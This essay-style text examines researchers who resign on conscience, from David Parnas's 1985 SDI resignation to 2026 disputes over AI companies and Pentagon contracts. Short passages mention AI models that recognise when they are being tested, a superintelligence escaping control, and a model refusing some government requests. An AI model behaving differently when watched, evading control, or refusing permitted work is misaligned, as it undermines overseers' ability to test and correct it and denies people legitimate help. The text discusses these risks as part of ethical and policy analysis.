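| | May she refuse a task? | May she be dismissed? | May she be compelled? | May she lose a clearance or visa? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only in special cases, such as a religious objection or a clear conflict with public policy | Yes, in most other cases | Not in a civilian job, though a new draft could put her in uniform | Yes; many foreign workers have 60 days to find a new employer |
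| Germany | Yes, if the conflict is serious and outweighs the employer's interests | Yes, if the employer has no other suitable work | Not in peacetime; in a state of defence, the government can assign men to civilian jobs and restrict quitting | Yes; the authorities can shorten a residence permit that depends on the job |
| Britain | Sometimes, if her objection is a protected belief and the employer cannot justify insisting | Yes, if the employer has a fair reason and does not discriminate | Not under ordinary law, but Parliament allowed it in the Second World War | Yes; a sponsored worker usually has about 60 days to find a new sponsor |
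| China | No general right based on conscience | Yes, for a serious breach of the employer's rules | Yes, after mobilisation; she must also assist intelligence work | Yes; a citizen may also need permission to travel abroad |

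## Researchers who quit although others would replace them

A conscience clause would protect an engineer who refuses a task, but her employer could still give the task to somebody else. She might wonder whether refusing achieves anything, and whether it can be right even if it doesn't. David Parnas and Jacob Coxon both left projects that could continue without them. Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on an American missile shield because he thought nobody could ever trust the shield to work. Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared what would happen if companies like it succeeded.

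### Why Parnas did not trust the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Its computers would have to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check whether they had hit. In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge offered Parnas $1,000 a day to join a panel on the system's software. According to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), he concluded after the panel's first meeting that the task was impossible, and he resigned on 28 June.

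Parnas had no general objection to weapons. He had helped develop software for a Navy attack aircraft and still advised the Navy. He sent eight short essays with his resignation, published as Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. His main argument was as follows:

1. Programmers cannot know exactly what the software must do, because that depends on warheads and decoys that the enemy can change on the day of the attack.
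2. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
3. Large programs become reliable only after people have used them and fixed what went wrong, and an attack lasting perhaps half an hour would leave no time for repairs.
4. So nobody could be confident that the system would work the first time it was needed.

Parnas thought these problems were worse for software than for most machines. In a machine that engineers can describe with continuous functions, a small change has a small effect, but a tiny mistake in a program can make all of it fail. A big program also has too many possible states to test them all. He did not expect mathematical proofs to help, since those he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and SDI's specification would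 have been partly a guess about Soviet plans.

Commander James Offutt of the SDI office told Mohr it was "probably true" that existing methods would not produce reliable software, but said that SDI was a research programme meant to find better ones and that computer simulations could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, argued in a debate at MIT that engineers could make the software reliable by dividing it into modules and arranging them in a hierarchy.

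Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, concludes that Seitz did not refute Parnas, because Seitz explained how to build the system but not how to find out whether it worked. Simulation has a similar weakness, since its designers would have to guess how the enemy would attack. Bowyer adds that a defence against a handful of missiles from a weaker state seems more feasible, because engineers could give it plenty of spare capacity. Parnas's argument is therefore strongest against the shield Reagan had asked for.

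### Professional duty and the "pot of gold"

In his resignation letter, Parnas wrote that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had "no technological magic" that would accomplish the goal. According to a student website at Stanford University, he thought professionals had a duty to take responsibility for their own actions, not to ignore ethics, and to make sure they were solving a real problem.

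If he had stayed on the panel, whose job was to give advice, he could have said the same thing there only as one voice among nine, and he noted that every member stood to profit if the programme continued. His public explanation mattered more than his absence, because he expected the panel to carry on without him. He told Offutt he was "quite certain" that the office could find experts who disagreed with him.

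Some colleagues told Parnas they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. In the last of his essays he asked whether it was honest to take money the public had given in the hope of a shield. He said he was no expert on morals and left the question open. He could have answered no, because a researcher who takes the money and keeps quiet about her doubts helps to mislead the people paying her.

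Parnas thought the Pentagon wasted much of its research money because few of the officials who chose projects were successful researchers or experienced system builders. He argued that any good work SDI was paying for had uses far beyond missile defence, and that teams of scientists and engineers should manage it in a separate programme. His proposal would not have persuaded a professor whose laboratory needed money that year. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he complained that scientists who knew Reagan's shield wasn't real kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory".

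Such a scientist could have added that another laboratory would take the grant if hers refused it. That is a reasonable argument for taking the money, since she might spend it better than the next applicant, but it does not excuse pretending that the shield would work.

Other defenders thought SDI was useful even if it was unworkable. Bowyer mentions the claim that the Soviet Union damaged itself by trying to respond to SDI, and a later argument that even a faulty defence would make an enemy hesitate. Historians disagree about how much SDI contributed to the Soviet collapse. A bluff might have been good strategy, but it required the American public to pay for a shield without knowing it was a bluff. Parnas (1986) pointed out in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country that did not trust its shield could not give up nuclear deterrence, and giving it up was the reason for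 wanting a shield.

### The pledge to refuse Star Wars money

In the spring of 1985 the SDI office began recruiting academics and soon had about 3,000 enquiries. In response, faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois pledged not to seek or accept its money. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reprints the pledge. The signers believed that a missile shield for the whole population was not feasible and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race. They also expected SDI money to bring secrecy to universities, and they argued that even people who opposed SDI would contribute to its "political acceptance" by taking part.

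The last argument partly answers the claim that someone else would do the work. The government can find another physicist to run the same experiment more easily than it can replace the name of a famous university.

By 1986, 3,850 professors and senior researchers and 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers had signed. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty members had signed by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today. Computer scientists at Berkeley, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, published their own refusal (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985), in *Statement on Star Wars*).

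The pledge did not leave SDI short of researchers. Even at Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in contracts. But the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* notes that the signers could have refused the money silently, and that they signed a petition to tell Congress and the public what they thought.

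The message was broadly accurate. Physics Today (1986) reported a survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed SDI by nearly two to one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against space weapons, paid for the survey but hired a polling firm to conduct it. Congress gave SDI less money than Reagan asked for, but it had started doing so before the pledge. The government abandoned SDI's name and original goal in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The pledge probably added to Congress's doubts, but nobody can say by how much.

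Jack Ruina, who had argued against missile defences at Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, had deep concerns about SDI too. Even so, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he warned against pressing colleagues to refuse SDI money, because academics also judge one another's work. The danger is real for a junior physicist whose professor asks her to sign a pledge to refuse it. That is a reason to keep such pledges out of hiring and peer review, but not to stop making them. Some scientists also supported SDI sincerely. A group at a seminar in Washington in November 1985 called defence "morally preferable" to threatening retaliation, and someone who believed that could do the research in good conscience if she was honest about its chances of success.

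A professor who refuses a grant usually loses less than an engineer in industry who resigns. Parnas kept his university post and, to his surprise, his military contracts, though he later decided he wanted no more American ones. Richard Ruquist left a major SDI contractor in February 1987 to criticise the programme freely. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988) that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

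### Coxon and the race to superintelligence

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Unlike researchers who have resigned over military contracts, he objected to what the companies were trying to build, regardless of the customer.

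He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

Anthropic has used much the same argument about itself. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). This applies the replaceability argument to a company, as the rival-threat argument applies it to a country. The argument could be true of the most careful company in a race. But if every company thinks it is the most careful, most will be wrong, and they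 will all keep racing.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of China". He believed that no company could build superintelligence responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

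He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could not profit from exaggerating how powerful the company's technology was. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning did little to promote that company.

Several people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he considered the risk from current models low. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

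Those are companies' reasons. An alignment researcher has a further reason to stay, because her work may make the models safer and her replacement might care less or know less. Coxon had a weaker reason of this kind, since pretraining mainly makes models more capable.

His post had more than 100 million views within days. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development that month, although Sanders had already been working on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post's views with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

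Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference, because the public had turned against AI data centres earlier in the year. He warns that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for offering too little detail and evidence. This is fair when he is compared with Parnas, who gave reasons that other engineers could check. But Coxon's most important claim was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed this while still working there. Their agreement is good evidence that insiders believe this, but weaker evidence that the belief is true.

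Other researchers have moved from AI companies to organisations that test the companies' models. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded the group now called METR, which studies whether models could become dangerous. Geoffrey Irving moved from Google DeepMind to the British government's AI Security Institute. A researcher who does this can keep working on the same dangers without helping a company win the race. But she can see and change less than she could from inside, and she still depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

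### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of a replaceable scientist in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the work will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

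A consequentialist judges acts only by their results. If George takes the job, his family will have an income and the weapons research will go more slowly, so it seems that he should accept and might even have a duty to.

Williams doubted this answer because consequentialism makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. George has built his life partly around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons. If he has to set that opposition aside whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and what she most deeply cares about.

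One reply is that George should care about the people the weapons might kill, who would be better off if he took the job. If he is committed to there being fewer such weapons, taking the job serves that commitment. But he may instead be committed to not making them himself, as a doctor might refuse to take part in torture even if a crueller doctor would replace her. Most people understand that refusal and would not call it selfish.

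The consequentialist answer also has a practical problem. George helps only if he works less zealously than the other man would have, so he has to disappoint the people who hired him, perhaps for decades. He may come to enjoy the chemistry, or want a promotion, and end up working just as hard.

Jonathan Glover examined the scientist's excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated two claims that people often confuse. He rejected the first, that one person's contribution is too small to matter, with a case much like Parfit's torturers. If a hundred bandits each take one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans, no single theft is noticeable, but the bowls end up empty.

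The other claim is that someone else would do exactly the same thing. The bean example does not refute this, because if one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose as much food. Here Glover looked for side effects of refusing, such as the example it sets and its effect on the person who refuses. He thought these often matter more than people admit. But if there were none, he saw little merit in keeping one's own hands clean when the result was no better, or worse, for everyone else.

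Williams and Glover disagree most when the work is plainly wrong and the replacement is certain. Kutz's account of complicity supports Williams, since it holds people accountable for the wrongs they knowingly join in, whatever difference they make. On that view, George may refuse to help make chemical weapons even if his refusal changes nothing. But the work in many national AI project jobs is not wrong in itself, and the worry is about what it may lead to. A recruit offered one of those jobs has more reason to work out, as Glover suggests, what her refusal would change.

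### What one resignation changes

Suppose a researcher works on a project with 1,000 staff, each of whom produces 100 units of progress a year, and she thinks this progress is dangerous. If she resigns and her replacement is 90 per cent as productive, the project loses only 10 units a year. If her replacement is keener than she is, as in George's case, and produces 110 units, the project gains 10.

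The other effects could be larger. The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how to do the sum for one year.

| Effect of resigning | Assumption | Progress removed |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive replacement | He produces 90 units, not 100 | 10 |
| Scarce talent | The job stays empty for three months, so the project also loses a quarter of his 90 units | 22.5 |
| Example | Each of 100 colleagues becomes 1 percentage point more likely to leave, at a cost of 32.5 units per departure | 32.5 |
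| Public signal | A 1 in 1,000 chance of new rules that slow the whole project by 10 per cent | 10 |
| Lost inside influence | She gives up a 1 per cent chance of persuading managers to drop 5 per cent of the project | −50 |
| **Total** | | **25** |

On these assumptions she should leave. If her chance of persuading the managers were 2 per cent, she would give up 100 units of influence and the total for leaving would be −25, so she should stay. The two options are equal at 1.5 per cent, and hardly anyone could estimate her own influence that precisely.

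The sum leaves out the effects of her resignation elsewhere. It does some harm if her replacement would otherwise have worked on AI safety, and some good if he would have joined a more reckless competitor. What she does next may matter more than either effect. If she leaves to test models at an institute, her work there does further good, but if she moves to a rival company, she may simply speed up a different part of the race. Coxon had already tried moving to a more careful company.

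It also helps to explain why Coxon could be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay. After four months in a large company, Coxon probably had little influence to lose. Hubinger leads the team that works on the problem they both fear, so he would lose more by leaving. By staying, he also strengthened Coxon's warning, because readers could not dismiss it as one unhappy former employee's complaint.

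People who stay tend to overrate their influence, because the belief lets them keep a good job. American officials faced a similar choice during Donald Trump's first term. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) reports that more than a hundred resigned on principle, while others stayed and resisted from within. Clark borrows the phrase "operational maneuvering room" from the philosopher David Luban for what an official needs to soften a harmful policy. A researcher can judge how much of this room she has by listing what her objections have changed in the past year. If she can't name anything, her influence is probably close to zero.

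### Futile work and dangerous work

The calculation is very different for someone like Parnas, who thought the work would fail. If nobody can build a trustworthy shield, it doesn't matter how productive a replacement would be. The harm is the wasted money and the false belief that the country is safe. Resigning silently would do almost nothing about either, so a person who leaves futile work should explain why if she can.

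When work is dangerous because it may succeed, even a researcher's silent departure can help, provided she is hard to replace and was making the system more capable. If she was testing its safety, leaving may increase the danger. Explaining her reasons is also riskier than it was for Parnas, who could publish his whole argument without helping anyone build a missile shield. An AI researcher who explains in detail why a new method frightens her may teach that method to a competitor, and her warning that the technology will be very powerful may convince another government to hurry.

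A project can be dangerous even if it cannot achieve its goal. Parnas said in a 1987 interview that SDI would provoke countermeasures and more nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union would have to plan for a shield that might work. A targeting system that often mistakes homes for military sites is also dangerous if an army relies on it.

Superintelligence combines the two in another way. Coxon and Hubinger fear that companies will succeed in making AI extremely capable but fail to control it. Parnas's argument about missile defence applies fairly well to controlling it. Engineers cannot specify in advance everything a system cleverer than them might try. Realistic tests are difficult because, as Coxon told Axios, models "know when they're being tested". If such a system escaped control, there might be no time to repair the mistake.

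The comparison is not exact, since AI companies can learn from weaker models before they build stronger ones, whereas nobody could learn from a smaller nuclear war first. But those lessons may not apply to a much more capable system. A recruit who is told that a project's safeguards will hold could therefore ask how its managers would find out if they were wrong, and whether they would still have time to respond.

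## The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2026

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because of what AI companies were trying to build, while other researchers objected to what the Pentagon might do with the models. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed the leading American AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, OpenAI and Google signed contracts, and Google employees had to decide whether they could keep working there.

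### From Project Maven to the ultimatum

Google first faced this kind of dispute in 2018, over a Pentagon programme called Project Maven that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and around a dozen resigned. Google then said it would not pursue follow-on work (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it dropped both restrictions, in an announcement that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote.

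Anthropic had sought military customers. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

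In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

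Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. The Act can compel a company but not its employees. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

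Amodei replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, one of his under-secretaries, was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing that they were "very close".

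OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February and said the deal protected the same two red lines. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business, called the deal's protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

In late April, Google signed a contract that reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". It states that nobody should use the model for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

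### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. Their written case for the measures was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Lin found that the company cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it.

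The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Reuters (2026) reported in *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

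Katsas's fear has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a federal health agency in 2025. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and can reject one that refuses too much.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Anthropic out of its own purchases, but Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably grant it.

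### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about three months trying to stop Google from signing. The fullest account is his own *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026. It gives only his side of private dealings. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers cannot check his descriptions of them.

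He began in January, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the officers' department. He guessed that Google's managers would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, so he looked for the few people they could hardly replace. The most important was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

In late February about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. In March Dean joined other Google and OpenAI employees in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the brief made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on Google. They remembered Project Maven and feared that the company would back out again.

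Turner took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for Google's military contracts. Its main provisions were:

- Humans must control each use of force, except in defences against incoming munitions, and a neutral auditor must check that they do.
- Nobody may use Google's AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who are not already under investigation.
- A government that demands all-lawful-use terms must show Google the legal memos that declare its intended uses lawful.
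- The chief scientist appoints seven senior staff to review contracts. Management may overrule them, but a yearly report must tell AI employees when it does.

Turner took the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they passed him to their subordinates and never gave him a verdict. In late April he and more than 600 other employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified AI work. Google signed anyway, and Turner left without another job.

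Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding limits. This is a guess, since Dean may have argued hard and lost, and Turner reveals nothing that Dean said at lunch. Turner also criticises Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. At a conference in Paris in February, Russell called the Pentagon's threats an "extortion racket" and said his association would try to poll its members on a statement. The association never held the poll, though Russell had said it would depend on time, and Turner does not know what else Russell may have done in private.

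Google has replied to its critics in general terms, telling the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns. That does not explain what happened to Turner's proposal, though no company has to adopt a research scientist's draft.

### Later resignations and the union

Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal by July. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, Google's phone software, said that management had "lost its moral compass".

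Others followed in the autumn. Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London, had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she was already troubled by Google's cloud contract with Israel. The day after news of the Pentagon deal broke, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and she resigned on 20 October. Taking leave let her stop contributing at once but delayed her public explanation by almost six months. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil".

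Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, had resigned earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified uses, EconoTimes reports. The BBC said other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

Some DeepMind staff have tried to unionise instead. In spring 2025, about 300 in London were reportedly seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. A union can make dissent safer, since a manager cannot easily single out one member of a large group. It has less power over military contracts. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The union could still ask for a right to move off military projects, and Google could agree if it wanted to keep its engineers.

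### What a seat at the table achieved

Hassabis has given the best-known defence of staying. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. He later tried to get DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. Hassabis told a biographer that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis. He thought it better to earn the trust of Google's leaders, because that would put him "at the table" when a safety question came up.

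An interviewer asked him whether selling AI to armed forces meant he had compromised. He said no, because in his view the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. Working with governments also helps Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He said the company still requires a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

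His argument about democratic values is a mild form of the rival-threat argument, and it is a good reason to help democracies defend themselves. But it does not show that Google had to accept every lawful use, since Turner's proposal would have permitted missile defence, logistics and much intelligence work.

The table compares what Google's insiders asked for with what they are known to have obtained.

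| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| No deal that crosses Anthropic's red lines (about 250 staff) | A contract that says Google's AI "should not" serve those uses without appropriate human oversight, which Turner considers non-binding |
| A court brief from Google itself in support of Anthropic (Turner) | None, though Microsoft filed one |
| A review body and a yearly report to staff (Turner) | No known change |
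| No classified AI work (more than 600 staff) | A classified contract |

This is a poor record, but insiders at Google have sometimes achieved more. On 11 February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google said it lacked the resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Reviewers could presumably stop that project because its purpose was clear. Under all-lawful-use terms they will see only a general contract, not the missions, so they will probably have less influence.

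Hassabis could reply that the contract would have been worse without him. Outsiders can't rule that out, but Turner judges Google's terms to be weaker than OpenAI's and close to the worst he could imagine, which leaves little room for a worse version. Hassabis might also be saving his influence for a bigger decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model. That is a respectable reason to lose one argument quietly, but someone who relies on it should decide in advance which decision that is, because otherwise they can give the same reason every time. The reason also applies better to Hassabis than to a junior engineer, who isn't included in these decisions.

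### The democratic objection

Many people think that neither Amodei nor Turner should have had a say in how the United States uses AI in war. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state has to defend its people, and both using a weapon and holding it back can cost lives.
2. In a democracy, such decisions belong to officials whom voters can remove and whom courts and legislators can restrain.
3. Executives and engineers have no such mandate, and they have financial interests and political views of their own.
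4. A supplier that forbids lawful uses of its product takes part of the decision away from those officials.
5. So suppliers and their staff should leave the limits on military AI to the law.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, defends this position in *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of views from Stanford. She compares Anthropic to a company that makes one component of the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how the air force flies it. She also thinks a strict rule requiring human control could be dangerous even in defence, for instance if the country had to intercept a nuclear missile faster than a person could react.

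The practical objection is also serious. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to a red line, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company to approve an exception.

The objection is strongest when applied to a company with different politics. People who admired Anthropic's refusal might be appalled if a satellite company's owner refused to let the army use his network to defend an ally. If suppliers may set conditions according to their consciences, the public has to accept the conditions each of them sets, including those it finds wrong. Advanced AI makes this worse because so few people can build it, and a few hundred researchers could end up with more influence over defence than millions of voters.

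### Three replies

Anthropic's lawyers answered that declining to sell something is not a veto. One of them told the appeals court in May that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin had made the same point in March, when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him there were many.

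Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government, accepts part of this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a critical supplier staying in place while reserving control over lawful uses. This is a better argument than Zegart's, because an army that has built its systems around one model cannot replace it quickly. But the Pentagon had known about Anthropic's two restrictions from the start and gave the company a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

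The F-35 comparison also fits only one of the restrictions. A manufacturer that warns that its part will fail above a certain temperature is not claiming authority over the war, and Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was mainly a warning of that kind. His case against mass surveillance was closer to making policy, because it depended more on his view that the law was inadequate.

His view had some support. In Langlotz and colleagues, privacy researcher Jennifer King explains that the government can buy people's location and browsing data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of medicine, adds that a decade ago human analysts could read only a tiny fraction of the intelligence that agencies collected, whereas AI can sift as much as thousands of analysts could. The shortage of analysts used to protect people where the law did not. Zegart answers that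 the Pentagon has never said it intends to break surveillance rules and that its intelligence work is aimed at foreigners. This gives some reassurance that officials will follow the rules, but King's point is that the rules themselves allow a great deal.

"Lawful" also often means whatever the government's lawyers have approved, sometimes in secret. Turner cites the American attacks on boats off Venezuela, which had killed 215 people by late June 2026 and which the Pentagon considers legal. Congress did not vote for all-lawful-use terms, which come from Hegseth's memo, so anyone who defends them in the name of voters is defending the executive branch's view of what voters have authorised.

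This reply justifies a company in refusing until the law addresses the issue, but not in deciding the question permanently. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised Anthropic's refusal and added that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". Turner's proposal likewise let Google retire its rules once Congress had passed substantial legislation.

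The democratic objection is easier to accept if suppliers are free to refuse, but Anthropic says its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that its ruling would threaten every defence contractor. Langlotz thinks private companies should not determine military strategy, but also that the government should not threaten a company's existence over its values. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill in Congress would forbid officials to designate a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

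After 27 February, every other AI company was negotiating with a Pentagon that had just shown what it might do to companies that refused its terms. That pressure partly excuses the companies that signed later. It excuses Google less than it would a small start-up, because Google could have survived losing its military business. Turner thinks, though, that Google also feared trouble in its antitrust cases.

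Defending an individual who resigns doesn't require any of these replies. When Liguori left, the Pentagon kept everything Google had promised it. As with a conscience clause, only a mass refusal would begin to work like a veto.

### What a pledge obliges

Some of Google's leaders had promised more than their colleagues. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind also signed as an organisation. Turner thinks that anyone who signed and still works at Google should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, openly renounce it, or resign.

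Whether they have broken it depends on what "support" means. Google has not agreed to build an autonomous weapon, and its contract discourages that use. A signer could argue that improving a general model supports such weapons no more than improving a computer chip does. That argument would be more plausible if Google sold the same model to everyone on the same terms, but Google has a contract with a military that wants autonomous weapons, has accepted terms that do not clearly forbid them, and has agreed to adjust its safety filters on request.

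Hassabis's best argument is that the world has changed since 2018. People may sometimes break a promise when keeping it would do great harm they could not have foreseen. But the signers made their promise because there were no strong international rules on these weapons, and there still are none. They also knew that rivals might build such weapons, which is why they called for rules. A more dangerous world makes the pledge harder to keep, but people make public pledges partly to show that they will keep them even when it is hard.

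A signer who has honestly changed his mind does not have to act on a view he no longer holds, but he owes an explanation to the people who relied on his word, such as researchers who joined DeepMind because its leaders had signed. The explanation is much more useful if it comes early, while colleagues can still decide what to do. If he says nothing, he also makes future pledges less credible, including those signed by other people.

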